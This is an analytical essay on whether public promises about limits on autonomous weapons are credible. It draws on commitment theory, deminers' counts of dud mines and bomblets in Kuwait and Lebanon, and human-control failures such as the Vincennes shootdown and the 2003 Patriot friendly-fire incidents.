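# How credible are public promises about behavioural limits in autonomous military systems?

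## What do these promises say, and what makes one credible?

An autonomous military system is a weapon, vehicle or piece of software that performs a military task, such as finding a target or firing at it, without a person directing each step. The US Navy has used a simple one since 1980. Governments and companies that build or field such systems usually promise the public that the machines will stay within limits, for example that a person will approve each strike or that a mine will disarm itself after a set time. The subject is getting attention in Washington. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, on plans for a new command at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command two months earlier.

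The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its public statement of nuclear weapons policy, promises that in all cases "the United States will maintain a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2025) quotes the pledge in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz had worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons.

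Outsiders cannot verify the pledge because they cannot inspect the command posts. Somebody also has to decide which actions count as "critical", and an officer who approves an alert based on a machine's summary is in the loop only in a limited sense. Many readers will believe the pledge anyway, and they may well be right. Their best reason is the government's self-interest rather than the pledge's wording, because the government has as much to fear as anyone else from a nuclear war started by a machine.

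### The vocabulary of autonomy

Governments have never agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. Public debate has largely borrowed its terms from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy first issued in 2012. The directive's wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

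The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy as an arguable example. This drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters as early as the 1990s.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition from the US company AeroVironment, could keep chasing a target that the operator had picked even after the radio link failed. A "specific target group" has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the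 swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system falls between these two. It selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The usual example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. According to Horowitz, a sailor normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track.

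Journalists and academics more often refer to a human "in the loop", who must approve each engagement, or "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Just Security matches the first term to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. The match is rough, because an operator who selects a whole formation of tanks has not approved each shot, and the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon control when it fires.

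A single product can also be given different labels. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Both statements can be true, since the first describes what the drone could do and the second describes how its users run it.

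The Pentagon promises neither arrangement for weapons in general. Its standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it has deliberately given that phrase no fixed meaning.

### Four kinds of promise

The Altius case shows why it helps to identify what a promise is about before deciding whether to believe it. Some promises are about a machine and others are about how its owners will act, and evidence that would be decisive for one promise can be useless for judging another.

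"The machine cannot do it" is a claim about engineering. Examples include a mine that must go dead when its battery runs down and a drone without any software for recognising targets. The economist Thomas Schelling gave similar examples in his work on commitment, such as trucks with a sign saying the driver does not control the alarm and lock, or two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and so destroy its usefulness. To check such a claim, an inspector tests a large sample, counts the failures, examines the parts and finds out who can alter the design. Software complicates the last step. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon system that needs senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also means that the people who control the code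 can remove a limit written in it whenever they want.

The promise "We will not let it" concerns a machine that could exceed a limit but whose owner says it won't. A demonstration on a test range proves almost nothing about this kind of promise, because the drone performs the same whether or not its unit intends to ask an operator before each strike. The useful evidence is operating rules, training records, engagement logs and candid investigations of strikes that went wrong, and the armed forces that made the promise hold nearly all of it.

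"It will be reviewed first" is a promise about procedure, though people often think it promises more. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A weapon can pass both reviews and remain fully autonomous, and Horowitz stresses that the policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. An outsider would want evidence that the reviews took place, and would want to know what the reviewers asked, how often they refused and which weapons were not reviewed. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need.

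The remaining promise is "we will not build it", which companies make more often than armed forces do. One contract or prototype can show that the promise has been broken, but no number of clean inspections can rule out a programme somewhere else. Budgets, customer lists and product catalogues help if everyone agrees on what "it" covers, and they may not. CSIS argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is as much a part of the weapon system as the drone is. On that view, a firm that sells only software may already have built what it promised not to build. The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and Horowitz adds that it does not limit research, experiments or prototypes.

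### Cheap talk and costly signals

Where direct evidence is missing, a listener can still ask what the promiser gives up by making the promise. Economists and political scientists call a statement cheap talk if an insincere party could make it just as easily as a sincere one. Cheap talk can still be informative. According to the summary in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024), the founding paper on the subject, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, showed that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer together. This is the best reason to believe the nuclear pledge. It is a much weaker reason to believe a promise about jammed drones, because the military gains a great deal by letting the machine carry on alone and the public's interest may differ.

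When interests diverge, the promiser has to change its own incentives. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes the essential move as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Simply calling $16,000 the limit would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than that. The seller can see that any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them.

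Using a bet with a third party as a commitment has a weakness that matters for military contracts: the seller may pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment binds only while the people who can release the promiser have no reason to do so. If a company promises the public that its software will not select targets, but the promise has legal force only in a contract with the military, the company and the military can agree to drop it without the public's consent.

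To be credible, a promise needs a recipient who can enforce it. Schelling observed that a company's legal "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden, is a power, because nobody would lend money to or sign a contract with a firm that could not be sued. Without enforcement, a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet, may find no way to make the oath believable.

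*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts costly signals between states into two types. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer if they break their word, typically one imposed by their own public. They sink costs when they spend something at the outset, such as by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

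In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that the two types differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next, and added two more types to cover the remaining combinations. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI |
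|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks its word | A public policy statement or a public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens | Large investments in test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification; tools that account for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once, but the sender can recover them by its later conduct | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

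Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. For three of the mechanisms, people found a signal with a small cost no more credible than one with no cost, and only a high cost made a difference. Reducible costs were the exception, and made signals more credible at every level. A token gesture, such as a modest ethics budget, should therefore do little to convince an audience.

CSET classifies public statements as "tying hands", which seems too generous for promises about weapons. A leader who threatens war and then backs down does so in public. But a promise of restraint has to be kept every day, mostly in secret, and the promiser may break it without any audience noticing. A public statement therefore doesn't bind the promiser unless somebody can detect a breach.

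### Five conditions

A working test drawn from this literature is that a promise is more credible if it is precise, observable by others, within the promiser's control, hard to withdraw, and damaging to the promiser if broken.

A credible promise must first be precise, because nobody can detect a breach of a vague one. Schelling advised anyone who makes a threat to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". He gave the example of the US agency that ran Marshall Plan aid, which announced in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The plan was hard to believe because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had gained or lost.

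"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same defect, though the Pentagon has a serious reason for it. US diplomats at the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement, as Just Security recounts, that the right level varies with the circumstances. A rule that a sailor must approve every shot would be precise, but a ship could be sunk if it were attacked by more missiles than the sailor could follow. Vague wording gives the military flexibility but makes the promise less credible, and a government may reasonably accept that trade-off.

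Others must also be able to observe whether the promiser complies. Schelling pointed out that a person who sells a vote in a secret ballot cannot prove how they voted, so the buyer may have to base payment on the election result. Promises about weapons often need a similar observable substitute. For example, an inspector could check whether a weapon has a lock that opens only on an operator's command, but not whether an officer truly weighed a decision. CSET acknowledges that openness for the sake of signalling is in tension with security. If an armed force publishes exactly when its weapons will not fire, its enemy can use that information to avoid attack.

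Control over the promised behaviour is the condition that suppliers most easily overlook. A company may sincerely promise that its model will never guide an autonomous weapon, but after delivery, keeping that promise depends on the customer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling models already in military use. A supplier under that rule may object to a forbidden use and refuse the next contract, but it cannot switch the model off.

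For a promise to be credible, breaking it must also harm the promiser, through the loss of money, contracts, office or reputation. The promise must be hard to withdraw too, or the promiser can avoid the penalty by cancelling it first. Horowitz noted in 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace Directive 3000.09. An army that changes its policy before deploying a weapon the old policy prohibited has not broken its promise, even if others relied on the old policy.

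### When it pays to keep one's word

Cost and observability combine in a simple inequality. Let G be what the promiser gains from breaking its word, L the loss if others find out, and p the chance that they both detect the breach and pin it on the promiser. A self-interested promiser keeps its word when

p × L > G.

Schelling wrote that many agreements hold only because a cheat would lose future dealings worth more than the momentary gain.

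Suppose G is 100 and L is 400. The promiser keeps its word only if p is above 100/400, or 0.25. At a p of 0.2, for example, the expected loss from cheating is 80, which is less than the gain. If war doubles the gain to 200, p must exceed 0.5. If the gain rises above 400, even certain exposure will not deter cheating. A promise that held for years of peace may therefore fail in the first week of fighting, even if the promiser is no less honest than before.

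The chance p is smaller than it looks because outsiders must both notice a breach and prove who was responsible. If they notice half of all breaches and can prove responsibility for 40% of those, p is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Proof is the harder part for autonomous weapons, because investigators can easily find a burnt-out convoy but cannot tell from the wreckage who or what selected it. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its maker, STM, disputes this.

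Schelling proposed dividing a large temptation into smaller ones. Two parties who would not trust each other with a million dollars at once may trust each other with small instalments, since each risks little at any step. If a military buys a system in ten batches and gains 10 from misusing each one, p need only be just over 0.025, provided that the military would still lose the full 400 for misusing a single batch. That condition is doubtful when the buyer has no other supplier it fears losing.

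The inequality describes the promiser's position, whereas a listener has to judge from the promise alone whether the promiser is sincere. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 50 sincerely mean to keep their AI out of autonomous weapons and 50 do not. If 80% of each group makes the pledge, 40 sincere and 40 insincere firms will have pledged, so a listener who initially saw a 50% chance that a given firm was sincere should stay at 50%. If 80% of the sincere firms pledge but only 20% of the insincere ones do, because pledging would lose them contracts they want, then 40 of the 50 pledging firms are sincere, and the listener should raise that estimate to 80%.

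Such a gain can shrink once customers and recruits come to expect the pledge, because more insincere firms will then copy it. If 60% of them do, the pledge raises a listener's confidence that a firm is sincere to only 57%.

The 80% is only the chance that a firm means its promise, and a firm that means it may still break it later. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came. Companies and ministries change leadership, and the official who made the promise may have left before any penalty is imposed. Suppose that over ten years 70% of sincere firms keep the pledge and 10% of insincere ones happen to. The chance that a pledging firm keeps its promise for the decade is then 0.8 × 0.7 plus 0.2 × 0.1, or 58%.

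The model can also err in the other direction, because some officers and engineers keep their word from conviction or discipline even when they would gain by cheating, and the inequality has no term for that. No one can measure p, L and G for a real weapon with much confidence. L may even be negative, if a frightened public applauds the government for dropping a limit in wartime. The model also leaves out accidental breaches of promises that everyone concerned wanted to keep, such as when a mine stays live because a component failed.

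## Did mines and bomblets built to disarm themselves do so?

Mines are among the oldest weapons that act without an operator, and governments have promised for more than a century that mines would disarm themselves on time. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving the minelayer's control, and anchored ones only if they became harmless as soon as they broke loose. Countries whose mines could not yet do this promised only to convert them as soon as possible.

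By the 1990s, promises about self-disarming land mines included failure rates. Outsiders can check these rates against deminers' counts of what remains on a battlefield.

### How a mine is meant to expire

Much of the case against land mines concerns the years after a war, when mines meant for soldiers still kill farmers and children. Armies that wanted to keep using mines therefore offered to limit how long the mines stayed active. Manufacturers later made a similar offer for cluster munitions, shells and bombs that scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets, some of which always fail to explode on landing.

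A self-destructing mine blows itself up when a timer runs out. A self-deactivating mine stops working because a part it needs, usually the battery, runs down for good. Deactivation is normally the backup to self-destruction, and it leaves the explosive on the ground.

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, quotes an Army manual on how US mines scattered by aircraft or artillery arm and destroy themselves. At launch the mine receives two arming signals, one usually physical, such as spin, and one electronic. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock. Once the mine has had time to settle, it tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% of mines fail the test and explode at once. The others are set to destroy themselves within 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. They begin to do so when 80% of that time has passed, so a four-hour mine may explode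 after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), sets the international standard for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and for those laid by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup deactivation feature included, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

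For 10,000 activated mines, that means up to 1,000 may remain after a month and up to 10 may still work after four months. If the timers fail 10% of the time, the most allowed, the batteries may still work in no more than 1% of the remaining mines, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the timers fail only 1% of the time, the batteries may still work in 10% of the remaining mines. Engineers who test the two parts separately can multiply the rates like this only if the failures are independent. The 990 or more remaining mines that no longer work still contain explosive, and a deminer has to treat each of them as live.

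The Protocol sets precise numerical limits but is loose about nearly everything else. The limits apply to how a mine is "designed and constructed", so a field full of duds does not in itself prove a breach. Anti-vehicle mines must self-destruct or self-neutralise only "to the extent feasible". Governments could postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years. No inspectors test anything, and the parties only report to each other and consult.

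### Counting mines in Kuwait

The Pentagon claimed far better figures for its own mines. According to GAO, it said self-destruction was 99.99% reliable and the battery backup more than 99.999% reliable. Multiplying the two failure rates gives about one surviving mine in a billion. The evidence came from proving-ground tests over 14 years, in which none of almost 67,000 mines remained live.

US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of them Gators, which aircraft dropped in cluster bombs. At a failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 should have failed. After the war Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. The company reported finding 1,977 US scatterable mines there.

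The Department of Defense (2002) called the CMS data questionable in its reply to GAO's draft. CMS had reported 746 duds of the RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432. The department also complained that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance. GAO could not explain the RAAM figure, but pointed out that the department had offered no alternative data and had used the same CMS data in its own calculations for Congress. The department's programme manager for mines had also visited the clearance operation in 1992 and judged its records thorough and accurate.

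The RAAM objection is fair, but it does not remove the discrepancy. Without any artillery-fired mines, there are still 1,046 dud Gators out of 116,770, or 0.9%. That is about 90 times the claimed rate, even if the other six sectors contained no duds. Some Pentagon experts suggested that US forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported. This is plausible, since the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording them, according to an Army report. But at the claimed rate, 1,046 duds would require more than 10 million Gators, and the US stockpile of land mines of all types was about 19 million.

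A better defence is that many of the duds may never have armed. In Gator tests, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground, and 95% of the surviving anti-personnel mines then armed. So about 6% of the anti-personnel mines would lie unexploded because their self-destruct timers never had a chance to work. If the 99.99% figure covers only mines that armed, the count in Kuwait does not strictly refute it.

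Even so, the Pentagon's claimed failure rate was a poor guide for soldiers in the field. According to the Army's 1998 manual, 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, 200 to 500 times the Pentagon's rate. Bomb disposal teams had instructions to wait 22 days before dealing with Gator duds, and then normally to blow them up from a distance. CMS staff also believed that Gators had exploded untouched more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat.

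The 1,977 mines contradict the Pentagon's claim, but they are only 1.7% of those used. Unless the other sectors held many more, the failure rate would have been well within the Protocol's 10% limit.

### Counting bomblets in Lebanon

In the talks that led to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, several governments wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices, or those with a failure rate below 1%. The M85, made by the state-owned Israel Military Industries, became the main example offered in favour of self-destruct devices. Human Rights Watch noted that experts had touted it as among the most reliable bomblets in existence.

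For *M85* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern checked the claim through fieldwork in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the bomblet in 2006. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity.

An artillery shell carries 49 M85 bomblets and releases them several hundred metres up. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls and unscrews the striker, and the spin from the shell then moves a small slide into the armed position. The slide's movement also lights a delay charge that burns for 15 seconds. The bomblet should explode on impact. If it does not, the delay charge should set it off a few seconds later. The backup has two weaknesses. It cannot work unless the bomblet has armed, and it uses the same detonator as the main fuze.

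Each shell leaves an empty casing and a separate base part. By searching a site and counting these parts, the team could work out how many shells had opened above it, multiply by the 49 bomblets in each shell, and compare the total with the number of duds. The team got firm results at three sites.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
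| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The team excluded shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds, and including them would raise that site's rate to 25%.

The sample is biased in the other direction because deminers heard only about places where somebody had found duds, so the three sites cannot give an average for all of Lebanon. At another site, not yet fully searched, a clearance group estimated a dud rate of only 1.5% to 3%. But selection alone can hardly explain the results. If the true rate were 1% and bomblets failed independently, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds.

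The manufacturer also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only duds that have armed. In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate committee, it compared this figure with rates of 20% to 40% for American bomblets, which appear to count all duds. About half of the M85 duds in Lebanon were armed, so the hazardous dud rate there was around 5%. Unarmed duds can also explode when handled roughly. Norwegian researchers imitated such handling by putting 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers for up to half an hour each, and 18 exploded.

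Defenders of the M85 argued that nobody could calculate its failure rate without Israel's firing records, which Israel had not released. Switzerland, among others, claimed that its own modified version was different. King and colleagues answered that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure. They conceded that the M85 failed much less often than the older American bomblets, but could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the self-destruct device.

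Norwegian People's Aid later recounted that the treaty's negotiators did not exempt bomblets merely for having such a device. The argument has since returned. The charity's *Notice of Re-Release*, published with a new issue of the study, cites Lithuania's 2024 notice of withdrawal from the treaty and rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. The charity adds that even at that rate, the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

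### The CBU-105

The CBU-105, a more sophisticated bomb made by the US company Textron, was supposed to avoid these problems. It releases 40 skeets, discs that search for vehicles with infrared and laser sensors. A skeet that finds no target should destroy itself within seconds, and if it fails to, its battery should soon run down. Norway's defence research institute, FFI (2007), thought that combining sensor-fuzed warheads with ordinary shells would be clearly better than using cluster weapons, despite the warheads' high price.

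Textron advertised a reliability above 99% for its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and US law barred the export of cluster munitions that left more than 1% unexploded. After the Saudi-led coalition began using the weapon in Yemen in 2015, human rights investigators photographed canisters on the ground with unexploded skeets still attached. A skeet that never leaves its canister cannot destroy itself, much like an M85 bomblet that never arms.

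This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Lebanon. It shows that failures happened, but there is no full count of skeets dropped and duds found from which to calculate a failure rate, so Textron's 99% may have been right or badly wrong. The rate is also hard to measure on a test range, because firing enough sensor-fuzed weapons for a statistically sound result would, in the judgment of King and colleagues, cost too much.

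The 2008 treaty exempts some sensor-fuzed weapons. They must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation, and contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. An inspector can check the number and weight without relying on a claimed failure rate. The CBU-105 doesn't qualify because its submunitions, called skeets, are too numerous and too light.

### Why the test range gave better numbers

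Norway's 2006 trial of its own M85 stock shows how a careful test can mislead. The army fired 9,408 bomblets and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. The target was flat, hard gravel, on which the impact fuze nearly always works, so the self-destruct device had a chance to act in only 35 cases. It worked in 26 of them, or 74%. Without the device there would have been 130 duds, a rate of 1.38%. Governments wanted to base an exemption on this device, but it prevented only a fifth of the failures in the trial.

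Soft ground and vegetation cushion a bomblet's fall, so more bomblets depend on the backup. Terrain also affects mines. GAO cites Army findings that 5% to 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges, and that some artillery-fired mines do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds.

Failure rates also depend on how a weapon is fired. A larger propellant charge makes a shell spin faster, which can jam or break the M85's fuze. With the largest charge in the Norwegian trial, the failure rate was 1.47%, and longer gun barrels, such as Israel's, allow even larger charges. Tired crews under fire also set fuzes wrongly. Conditions in Lebanon were fairly favourable for the M85, with professional crews, little return fire and mostly hard ground, so results elsewhere could be worse.

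Age probably explains little of the Lebanese result, since the bomblets dated from 1990 and had been well stored. Age is a greater worry for American mines. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* notes that the United States last produced them in 1997 and describes their failure rates as unpredictable and often unknown.

Militaries and manufacturers ran most of the tests, seldom published the details, and could choose which figures to combine. Britain's Ministry of Defence merged a 2.3% failure rate from a 2005 trial in Norway with a 0.74% rate from acceptance tests, and reported 1.9%. The people who counted unexploded bomblets in the field had interests too. Norwegian People's Aid opposed exempting self-destructing bomblets, and Norway's foreign ministry paid for the M85 study. But the study sets out its method site by site, so a critic could check the sums. In Kuwait,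 CMS was paid for the area it cleared rather than for each item it found, which gave it little reason to inflate the count.

### What the United States promises now

US policy on mines has changed several times. The January 2020 policy required activated mines to self-destruct within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*. The Pentagon argued, in questions and answers reproduced by Army Recognition, that this protected civilians better than the Protocol required. President Biden restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved sending some to Ukraine, according to Mutalov's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (2024).

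Hegseth reversed the Biden policy in a memo dated 2 December 2025. He called mines a "force multiplier", set out to lift the geographic limits on their use and asked for a new policy recommendation within 90 days, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Until a new policy is in place, the Department of War memo allows remotely delivered anti-personnel mines only if they are detectable and have self-destruct and self-deactivation features that comply with the Protocol. That is a promise to stay within the 10% limit, which is 1,000 times looser, and much easier to meet, than the 0.01% the Pentagon used to claim.

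The Pentagon promised in 2008 that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In November 2017 it dropped that commitment and let commanders keep using older stocks until replacements arrived. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, the Pentagon said it had chosen ones with a failure rate of no more than 2.35%. A July 2000 Army study cited by GAO had put the rate for artillery-fired M42 and M46 bomblets, the main American types, above 14%. Both figures could be right if the Pentagon picked unusually good batches, but only a count of unexploded bomblets in Ukraine could confirm that.

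Precise numbers made all these promises testable, and where deminers managed a proper count, the numbers turned out to be far too optimistic.

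## Does a promise of human control mean that a human decides?

The most common assurance about military AI is that a human stays in control. Outsiders usually have to take this on trust, because finding out whether an officer really made a decision is much harder than counting unexploded bomblets, as deminers can. In a few cases, something went wrong badly enough that investigators or journalists reconstructed what the human did.

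The best documented cases come from air defence, where crews have relied on computers for decades to tell them what is flying towards them.

### How air-defence crews classify a target

Aegis is the US Navy system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a "track", a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. A sailor then sends a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification, friend or foe), which an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. In 1988 a "Mode II" reply pointed to a military aircraft. Airliners used Mode III, but warplanes could send it too. The crew labels the track after weighing the reply, the aircraft's route, its radar emissions and its response to radio warnings. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft by itself.

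Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, leaves more of the classification to software. Its computer classifies a track by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria for different missiles and factoring in whether the object answered the IFF query. The operator sees the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

The operator's control over a launch depends on the mode. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches at any track that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. Aegis has more settings, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. In most of them, including "Auto SM", a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Only the "Auto-Special" setting lets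 the ship fire by itself at tracks that fit the captain's rules, and the crew can still stop it.

Changing the mode of a Phalanx gun can move the human from in the loop, where they must approve each attack, to on the loop, where they supervise and can intervene. Drones and sentry guns with switchable firing modes pose the same problem.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key, so a human was in the loop in the strictest sense.

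The tapes from the USS *Vincennes* had recorded the radar data and every button the operators pressed, so investigators could reconstruct the engagement second by second. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used, while the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. About three minutes later, a console on the ship briefly registered a reply in Mode II, a military identification code, and the crew identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner was sending only its civilian code. The Mode II reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the console kept querying the area around the airfield until an operator moved the setting by hand.

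Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, a sailor reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending towards them, when it was in fact climbing. The sailor's own console showed the altitude rising, as did that of the captain's air-warfare adviser, who passed on the report without checking it. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude. Navy medical experts suggested that the mistaken report resulted from "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that doesn't fit.

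Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision. Captain Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about four of them, but was mainly occupied with the boats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Crist thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and issued a letter of censure to the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one more piece of information would have been decisive when an aircraft was heading straight for the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe's view prevailed, and the defense secretary had the letter withdrawn. In either case, the radar data were accurate and the people misread the situation. The Navy could truthfully have said that a human made the decision, but human control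 did not make the passengers safer.

The Pentagon's first public account was also wrong. Crowe had said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes made the correction possible. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the investigation 47 days after the shootdown, and he and Crowe released its findings. Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators but disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

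### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded a correct display. Fifteen years later, a Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted an incorrect one.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria that a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

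The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had included little on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

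The board also identified causes outside the battery crew's control. The Army had programmed the computer with broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when it could have based them on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of IFF query, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew saw little of the wider air picture. US Central Command concluded that the battery crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

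Eleven days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the crew had orders to ready the launchers, not to fire them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. A supervisor who does not realise that the system is about to fire has no real chance to stop it.

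The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. But it found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A heavy missile attack would require such a design, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

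At that ratio, even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it will raise about ten false alarms, against nine real missiles, so a crew that always trusts the missile icon will be wrong more than half the time. If hundreds of missiles arrive and few friendly aircraft are flying, the same crew with the same software will nearly always be right. Whether an operator should trust the display therefore depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft as well as on the software's accuracy.

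The board recommended giving operators more control. An Army briefing in 2003 had already recommended running Patriot manually instead of automatically, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### Lavender

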